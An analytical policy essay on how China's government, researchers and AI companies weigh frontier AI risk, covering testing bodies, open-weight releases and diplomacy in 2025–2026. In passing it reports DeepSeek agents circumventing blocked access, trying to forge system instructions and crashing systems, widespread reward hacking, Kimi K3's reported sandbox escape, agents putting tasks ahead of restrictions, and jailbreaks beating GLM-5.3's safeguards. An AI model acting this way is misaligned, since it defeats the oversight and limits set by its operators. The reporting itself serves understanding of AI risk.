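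Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed warnings about existential risk. In July 2026 he and Xue sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), beside Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its principles include human oversight of AI systems and the ability to interrupt them. These activities show that prominent Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' worries, but reveal little about the government beyond its willingness to let the scientists take part.

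Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in MIRI's memo) has warned Party officials about the risks of advanced AI. He directs a safety institute under the Beijing municipal government, and he signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 September 2026 he published an article in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which educates Party officials. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Zeng wrote that nobody should develop or deploy artificial superintelligence until its controllability is guaranteed. He told officials to prepare for a "Chernobyl moment", and he wanted people to stay involved in any recursive self-improvement.

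The article is stronger evidence of official attitudes than Zeng's signature on a foreign letter, because the editors of a Party newspaper chose to put his case before the officials who carry out policy. But a signed article also lets the Party publish an idea without adopting it. Chinese industry also has different aims. Tang Jie of the AI company Z.ai has said that his company's goals are superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

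Zhou Bowen has the most practical role of the four. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and in March 2026 he became chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In 2025, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines", where a developer should strengthen safeguards, and "red lines", where it should suspend development or release.

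Zhou's appointment is better evidence about the government than anything the four have said, because he could now help turn the laboratory's methods into national standards. His vice-chairs include specialists from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. But the priorities TC260 published on 4 April were more modest than his remarks. They covered agents, safety guardrails, data protection, human-like services and ways to grade risks and companies, and none was specifically about weapons or self-improvement.

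Officials also hear from experts who are less alarmed. Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua professor, expects truly autonomous AGI to take 15 to 20 years, though he thinks the threat of CBRN misuse has already risen from low to medium. The two Chinese members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, come from industrial AI and cloud computing. Officials who want to see loss of control as a distant problem could easily find a respected scientist who agrees.

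### A safety institute for foreign audiences

After Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Singer and his co-authors describe a conference panel in June 2024 where Chinese participants welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have competed to become the national institute, and people put up websites claiming to represent it.

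The resulting coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is also under that ministry but had done little work on AI safety. Singer and his co-authors suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry.

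They also compare the association with the British institute, which had its own staff and money from the beginning.

| | CnAISDA in mid-2025 | British institute when founded |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | New government body |
| Dedicated staff | None apparent | More than 100 |
| Dedicated budget | None apparent | £50 million a year |
| Tests of frontier models | None of its own, though some members run them | A main task |
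| Main function | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Tests models, does research and works with other countries |

The association's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, said the association had government support. It is unclear which department gave that support. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

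The English and Chinese versions of the document presented at the launch also differ slightly. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance how much danger is too much, so foreign readers received the stronger version. The difference could simply be due to loose translation.

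Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in international discussions, though they think the association's leading members are sincerely worried about catastrophe. The evidence fits their view of the government's motive well. A government that wanted only a seat at meetings of safety institutes would create almost exactly this body, with an English website, eminent spokespeople and no inspectors. A worried government might also start with something small, but Beijing commits so little to the association that its existence is hardly evidence for one motive over the other.

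Singer and his co-authors proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the association's domestic influence. According to Concordia AI, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of a large state-linked think tank warned that people could misuse AI for CBRN weapons. Hosting the session gave the association a larger audience but no power over companies.

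The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organised in November 2025, shows more clearly how far experts' concern had spread. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the conference, with contributions from about 40 experts. It proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. But the politicians on the main stage talked mainly about other subjects. AI Safety in China noted that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

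### What CAICT tests and how it ranks the dangers

CAICT is closer to the government than the scientists are, because it belongs to the industry ministry and helps write national standards. Its choice of tests is therefore a better guide to official priorities than an open letter.

On 24 November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It tested whether the models wrote faulty code and whether they would help with cyberattacks. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The tests used three kinds of task, and AI Safety in China gives the main findings for each.

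| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Turning a request in words into code | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT thought the potential for misuse was lower |

An attacker who fails can try again, so the overall chance of getting working code can be higher than the 32.7% success rate. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would produce working code at least once about 86% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. But more sophisticated phrasing worked better, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of requests phrased that way.

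A body under the ministry that promotes the AI industry published these results, though they are unflattering to three of China's leading developers. Beijing would fear cyber misuse for reasons of state security, as Chen Yixin's essay shows, so the tests are stronger evidence of that fear than of a fear of uncontrollable machines.

On the same day, CAICT published a 58-page report that directly addresses loss of control. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control of AGI gets medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still wants officials to monitor the danger and prepare for it.

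This ranking is about the clearest statement from a state body of where loss of control stands among its concerns. The body called the danger very severe but ranked it below data leaks, so the ranking doesn't support the claim that Beijing is indifferent or the claim that it is frightened.

Whether the ranking is sensible depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak would do 10 units of harm and has a 90% chance of happening this year, while a loss of control would do 10,000 units and has a 1% chance. The expected harm is 9 units from the leak and 100 from the loss of control. But on a scale from "low" to "very high", the loss of control looks only a few steps worse than the leak, and its low probability is enough to move it down the list. Many Western researchers who worry about extinction would say CAICT has made this mistake. CAICT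 could answer that nobody knows whether the real chance of losing control is 1% or one in a million.

The report has other weaknesses. It cites a case of agents conversing in a non-human language as a sign that AI might develop self-awareness, but machines could do this without being aware of anything. It also doesn't discuss CBRN weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

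CAICT's attention soon widened. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, a new version of the tests it had introduced in 2024. According to Concordia AI, the benchmark adds three areas:

- *Frontier safety* covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- *Scenario safety* covers the use of AI in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.
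- *Safety in emerging applications* covers agents and the platforms that run them.

CAICT had listed ambitious categories before and then tested only a few of them. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For the first half of 2026, CAICT announced tests covering only part of the new benchmark, and it gave no clear date for the rest.

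CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. It invites companies to register for assessment, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register. The new benchmark shows that a state tester now considers deception and loss of control worth measuring. It would be stronger evidence of the government's views if officials required companies to take the tests and acted on the scores.

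Officials moved much faster when a danger was already in people's homes. In early 2026 that danger was OpenClaw, the "lobster" agent that Chen Yixin later warned about. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 also drafted a practical guide to installing, using and removing the agent. The government's own agencies acted within weeks, so this response is evidence about the government itself. It also fits CAICT's ranking, which puts likely faults above unlikely catastrophes.

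Likelihood can change quickly, though. In late 2025 researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions reported testing seven frontier models on realistic cyberattacks. The models completed some simple tasks, but none got past real defences, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. Less than a year later, Wang Lihong of the CAC told reporters about agents that had attacked real production systems.

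### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models repeatedly and publishes the trend, because one-off evaluations can't show whether models are becoming more dangerous. The platform's first report covered 15 Chinese and American developers in the third quarter of 2025.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest value on its Risk Index rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Each percentage is the change in the highest value that any model has reached so far, and that maximum cannot fall. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model available, but it is a poor guide to the average model.

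OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently had low risk scores in all four areas. Scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early, then fell in cyberattack and other areas. Chinese developers started from a worse position, but some seem to have improved their safeguards without a law requiring it.

Concordia AI's report of May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version used different tests, they would account for part of the rise. But the indices moved in the same direction in 2025, and the rise would be worrying even if it were half as large.

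The platform shows that people in Beijing can measure catastrophic risks in Chinese models and publish unfavorable findings about them. It isn't a government project, so its warnings are not the government's, but officials seem comfortable with it. Concordia AI launched the second version at the World AI Conference, and People's Daily and other outlets covered the first.

### What developers promise and publish

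Chinese companies have signed several sets of safety promises. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, endorsed commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The industry ministry guides the alliance, so a company had good reason to sign regardless of what it thought about the risks. DeepSeek was missing from a second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

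Three Chinese companies also joined an international pledge made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed it at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in 2025. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with specific levels of risk at which they would act. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy.

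Published test results are a stricter measure of conduct than signatures. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, and only nine had one by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

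The 3.6% figure probably makes flagship models look worse than they are, because it counts an obscure model from 2021 the same as a leading one from 2026. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing them. Another SemiAnalysis finding, which avoids the weighting problem, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyberattack, biological risk and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

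Chinese companies were also reluctant to answer questions. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply to a survey sent to nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's reviewers graded companies largely on public information, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The reviewers judged existential safety the weakest category across the industry.

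Developers say more in their technical papers. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read those that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all the laboratories were struggling with *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. A team at Alibaba concluded that this was an inevitable result of training towards an imperfect goal, and that nobody could simply patch it.

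DeepSeek gave the fullest warning about its own agents. It reported that a model had been denied access to an outside website and reached it by another route, had tried to forge official system instructions, and had crashed internal systems. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, wrote that increasingly capable agents "explore more aggressively" and had sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. MiniMax discussed reward hacking in mathematics and conversation but did not mention escapes from test environments. None of the papers described a model breaking through a properly secured environment or damaging another organisation's systems.

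In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment meant to keep it off the internet. Frontier Security ran the test itself, using benchmark software from Britain's AI Security Institute, as the fuller account in Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* shows. Other press accounts described the institute's role differently. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that the institute operated the environment, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) said that the institute had developed the environment.

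These reports undermine Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to show the risks that worry American companies. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly as capable as the leading American models of six months earlier. Chinese developers now see some of the same behaviour in their own laboratories, which gives them a reason to worry apart from foreign diplomacy.

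Some developers have begun to respond. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. By then Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was substantially safer than its predecessors, although it sometimes put completing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Global Times reported the assessment in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun has a commercial interest in outside testing and the newspaper is state-owned, but the finding about restrictions agrees with what DeepSeek wrote about its own agents.

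The state controls much of what the public learns when something goes wrong. Under rules from 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. According to Colville, Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its model had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says she expects Beijing would withhold information after a major incident.

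Officials may therefore know much more about the failures of Chinese models than foreigners do. The small number of published tests is poor evidence that Beijing is unconcerned, since the government could be worried and still prefer to receive bad news in private. But with so few published tests, other governments would struggle to check whether Chinese developers are keeping a promise.

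## Industrial policy, open models and the refusal to slow down

The Chinese government wants AI adopted quickly. It has set numerical targets and deadlines for adoption, but none for protecting people from an AI catastrophe. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Beijing puts safety first.

### Targets and money

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, directing ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy's adoption target for smart devices and agents is 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council wants China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. A short passage on safety covers opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination, but not loss of control.

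In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Central Committee called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips. It also asked for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules on AI. On 15 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave nearly the same list when reporters asked about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat. This part of his answer repeated Party wording from 11 months earlier, so it reveals little about how Beijing took the warnings.

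The state has committed large sums to these aims. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025 it helped set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund for AI companies. That March, state planners announced a venture fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other new technologies. These sums overlap, and some of the money has to come from local governments and private investors, so their total would overstate what Beijing spends. China's AI safety association, by contrast, appeared to have no budget of its own in mid-2025.

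Local officials have their own reasons to hurry. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what its four contributors learned around the World AI Conference in July. One of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, writes that regional leaders are responsible for jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation and social stability. A mayor would be blamed for an accident that caused unrest, but not for slightly raising the chance of a global disaster. Graylin also reports that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, and that the state already owns part of DeepSeek. Ownership gives the state a reason to want growth, though it would also make a company easier to restrain.

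All this shows that growth comes first in the budget. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because AI Plus measures how widely people use the technology, and China might reach 90% with models not much better than those it already has. A paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, draws a similar distinction. According to *Two Loops* (2026), American laboratories concentrate their money on frontier models that need enormous computing power, while China, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, has organised itself around open development and rapid deployment.

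The chip fund is harder to reconcile with caution, since better chips would let Chinese companies train stronger models. Wide adoption of AI would also make a later pause more disruptive, because factories and hospitals would by then depend on it.

### Why officials favour open models

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) estimates that training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million, and the developer then lets anyone download it. Companies do this partly to make money. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that they hope to win market share and sell cloud and support services to the firms that adopt their models. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay little for text chatbots, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth.

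The government has further reasons to support open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power. An open model also gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They therefore knew how quickly a free model could help a country catch up.

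Open releases also have a diplomatic benefit. They have put Chinese technology into offices and software around the world, and people who build on it may think better of China, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out. Xi made openness the first of his four recommendations in Shanghai. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same collection as Graylin, interprets this as a long-term commitment and a rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months in frontier AI decides everything.

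Framework 3.0 admits that a developer cannot repair every copy of an open model once it is in circulation. The developer also cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. A user with modest skills can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled.

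Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models could find large numbers of flaws in China's infrastructure. A Chinese open-weight model with similar abilities should also trouble Beijing, because foreign intelligence agencies and criminals could use it.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. American models with tighter restrictions were less useful, the report said.

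### GLM-5.3 and the signs of caution

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It published the weights on 28 August (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

The GLM-5.3 licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially. It requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. The requirement would apply to a large cloud company but not to a group of hackers, who would ignore a licence anyway.

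A month later, researchers at Anthropic tested what the two weeks had achieved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants restrictions on China, so an independent test would be more convincing. But the result is plausible, because even good safeguards are hard to preserve in a model that anyone can alter.

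The delay was a weak signal of concern about safety, because Z.ai gave up only two weeks, earned some good publicity and then released the weights anyway. The company also made the announcement itself, and nothing in these accounts shows that officials asked for the delay. Still, Z.ai treated releasing the weights as a separate and more serious step than offering the model, as safety researchers have long wanted developers to do.

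Officials had begun to worry about open models before that. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Yet when Graylin asked about this in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories told him they faced no pressure to close their models. He suggests that the companies did not yet know, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the plan was narrower than the reports implied.

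Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. The government has not been strict so far. Tech Policy Press infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk.

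On 30 September Concordia AI published a study of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models, asking in the title whether it was safe for the country to open-source its best ones. On 29 October it analysed China's new AI export controls and concluded that they were "not the end of open weight".

Caution about open models is growing. A rule that keeps the most capable models inside China would protect against foreign hackers and rivals, but it would not protect against a model that escaped its Chinese operators' control or stop anyone from training a stronger one.

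### The exchange of September 2026

Amodei published his call to slow frontier development on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said they agreed. Altman said the pace of AI progress "should be slower".

Chinese state media attacked the proposal at once. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September and said its real purpose was to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. On 14 September China Daily described a "coordinated play" by the three Americans to preserve their country's dominance, and compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo, at the Foreign Ministry, complained that day of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

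On 15 September, by contrast, he said AI was developing at "an incredible speed", so governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from "getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to take the main role.

The two statements are compatible. On the 14th Guo objected to the Americans' motives, and on the 15th he described a danger and said who should deal with it. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a commentary in The Straits Times, describes Beijing's demand as an equal seat where countries set AI standards. But Guo's statement on the 15th added little, because much of it, including the warning about control, repeated Xi's speech in July.

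The Chinese suspicion had some basis. Amodei wanted the slowdown to last only as long as the American lead allowed, and to keep restrictions on China in place. By 16 September Qi was reporting that Chinese experts thought Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China.

One weakness in the accusation is that an American slowdown would preserve the American lead only if something also slowed China, such as tighter chip controls or an international rule that binds both countries. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and would normally advance as fast as American ones. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress while the Chinese made twelve, and the gap would close. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because China would gain from it, while the Global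 Times opposed Amodei's plan because China would lose. They can't both be right about the same slowdown. Who would gain depends largely on the terms, which nobody had yet negotiated.

### Does a follower feel less risk?

Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they feel the risks of AI, which could explain Chinese calm about those risks without reference to American motives. Huawei sells the chips that developers would use to speed up, though Xu also acknowledged a need for balance.

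His argument is psychologically plausible. A laboratory whose models cannot break into a computer has no frightening incident to investigate, and its managers have little reason to pay for a team to prevent one. If he is right, concern will rise with capability. This has begun to happen at DeepSeek, whose founder co-wrote a paper that called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", The Korea Times notes.

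This argument depends heavily on how far behind China is, and estimates vary widely. Leading Chinese founders put the gap at about two years, according to Cheung and Wang, while the joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 put it at roughly six months. Founders who want more chips have some reason to stress the gap, but an official who believes them may think there is plenty of time.

Xu's suggestion is much better as an explanation than as advice. A follower can learn from the leader's accidents without repeating them, as Wang Lihong of the CAC did in her warning of 1 September. A country that waits to see the danger in its own models may see it too late if its companies have already published the weights.

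China may be more exposed than its position in the AI race suggests. Korea Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, and says Chinese industry has put significantly more resources into agents. She also cites Zilan Qian's argument that Chinese work on recursive self-improvement has gone further than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

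### Gao Wen and Gong Ke in Hong Kong

Amodei and Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November 2026. Two days later, universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore opened a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong, according to Xinhua, and several senior Chinese experts there rejected the appeals. The title of Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, overstates the experts' rank. They are scientists and advisers, and none of them speaks for the Politburo.

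At this forum, Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, put development first but made an exception for systems that can change their own goals. Otherwise, he wanted regulators to focus on making AI reliable, according to 72news.ru.

Gong Ke thought that evidence and markets should set the pace of AI, and that China should ignore powerful people with their own interests. He called AI an engineered system, unlike a force of nature beyond human control. He compared it with civil aviation, including the mandatory reporting of incidents, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

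The aviation comparison supports more restraint than Gong seems to want. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers, which can take years, and they ground a whole fleet when they find a serious fault. Aviation also became safe partly because people could study each crash and improve the next aircraft. People who fear an irreversible loss of control of AI doubt that anyone would get the chance to learn from it and try again.

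Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, moderated the discussion. DonanımHaber reports his view that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. He wanted constant monitoring of how models behave instead of a slowdown. Xue can hardly regard the danger as remote if he believes AI is already improving itself, so he must think that people can manage it.

### Indifference, distrust or confidence

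Three explanations could account for China's refusal to slow down, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Officials warn foreigners about extreme risks but do little at home | Growth targets with no matching safety targets; no weapons questions required in chatbot tests | Framework 3.0's warnings to Chinese developers; the July talks about restricting Chinese models |
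| Distrust of the proposer | Beijing rejects American plans but welcomes similar ones where it has an equal say | The September editorials; Guo's appeal to the United Nations | Gao's belief that development comes first, whoever asks for a slowdown |
| Belief that the danger is distant or manageable | Officials favour monitoring, standards and limits on particular systems, and oppose a general slowdown | Gong on aviation; Xue on monitoring; Xu on feeling the risk | Framework 3.0's doubt about whether people can foresee and control AI's progress |

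The editorials are poor evidence that Beijing is acting out of distrust rather than indifference to AI risk. An indifferent government would also have accused Amodei of trying to hold China back, because the accusation is useful.

Private conversations are somewhat better. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. Their most common request was that Washington take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. Several told him that if Americans cared about safety they would let China have more chips, since laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. This argument serves their own interests, but the shortage is real. Washington has since given them more reason for distrust, or at least for complaint. It has threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Beijing has vowed to retaliate, according to Semafor's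 *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*.

Graylin also provides the best evidence for indifference. He found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as obeying the rules and give loss of control hardly any priority. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, formed nearly the opposite impression. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought foreigners should now take China's safety researchers seriously.

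Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and testing bodies. Indifference describes many Chinese developers fairly well, but not the officials and experts who wrote about models that resist shutdown.

The belief that AI is manageable explains the most evidence. It explains why the government published a framework on loss of control and rejected a slowdown on the same day, 14 September. It also fits what Chinese experts say when advising their own country, and the ranking by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which rated loss of control as very severe but unlikely in the near term. Distrust probably explains the angry tone in September, and would make Beijing slow to accept American evidence that the danger is closer than it thinks.

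Chinese officials are betting that their engineers can keep up with the risks, but they could change their minds. If they came to think that monitoring and emergency plans would not work, perhaps after a serious accident with a Chinese model, they would have a reason to slow down that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

### What Washington did in the same months

The American government did not agree to slow down either. On 14 September, the day of Guo's complaint, Donald Trump compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. "Whoever wins AI, wins!" he wrote, according to ETV Bharat. Trump dismissed the danger itself, whereas Guo had questioned the motives of those warning of it. Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves.

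In its public statements that week, Beijing took the risk more seriously than the White House did. China also requires companies to register and test a chatbot before releasing it to the public, and in 2023 the government let companies fall months behind while it finished the rules. Beijing's September refusal to slow down is no more proof of indifference than Washington's.

The comparison between companies is less flattering to China. The call for a slower pace came from the heads of leading American developers, and the best-known answer from a Chinese executive was Xu's suggestion to go faster. American companies also keep their best models closed. They do this largely to charge for access and recover the cost of training, but it still lets them withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

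When the US and Chinese governments restricted their own companies' models, they chose similar measures. In early June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, and it had lifted them by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington. By then China was considering its own controls, and it had new ones by late October. Export controls limit which foreigners may use a model but don't stop its developer from training the next one.

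## What China has agreed to with other states

Since 2023 China has signed or endorsed several international texts on AI, but none of them limits how powerful a model its developers may build. Promises to other governments are useful evidence of Beijing's views because they are more awkward to drop than domestic rules, which it can change at will. A refusal to make such a promise can be just as informative.

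| Text | Date | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed |
| US political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Declined |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Proposed |
| Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI | November 2023 | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | May 2024 | Declined |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | July 2024 | Proposed, and the General Assembly adopted it |
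| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Declined |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive AI | February 2025 | Signed |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Proposed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Declined |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Proposed and signed |
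| AI dialogue and incident channel with the United States | September 2026 | Agreed |

Most of these are political statements that no court or inspector can enforce. The July 2026 agreement is the only one in treaty form, and it sets up an organization but does not restrict AI.

### Where the declarations mention catastrophe

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse. He called for a system of risk warnings and for people to keep the ability to halt AI at critical moments. He also accused unnamed developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology to preserve their own dominance. Later Chinese statements have usually addressed both control over AI and access to it.

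In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that control problems could arise relating to "alignment with human intent". This wording is closer to the language of alignment researchers than anything in Xi's speech in Shanghai. But Beijing had reason to sign whether or not it shared these concerns, so its signature shows only that it was willing to accept the wording in a joint text.

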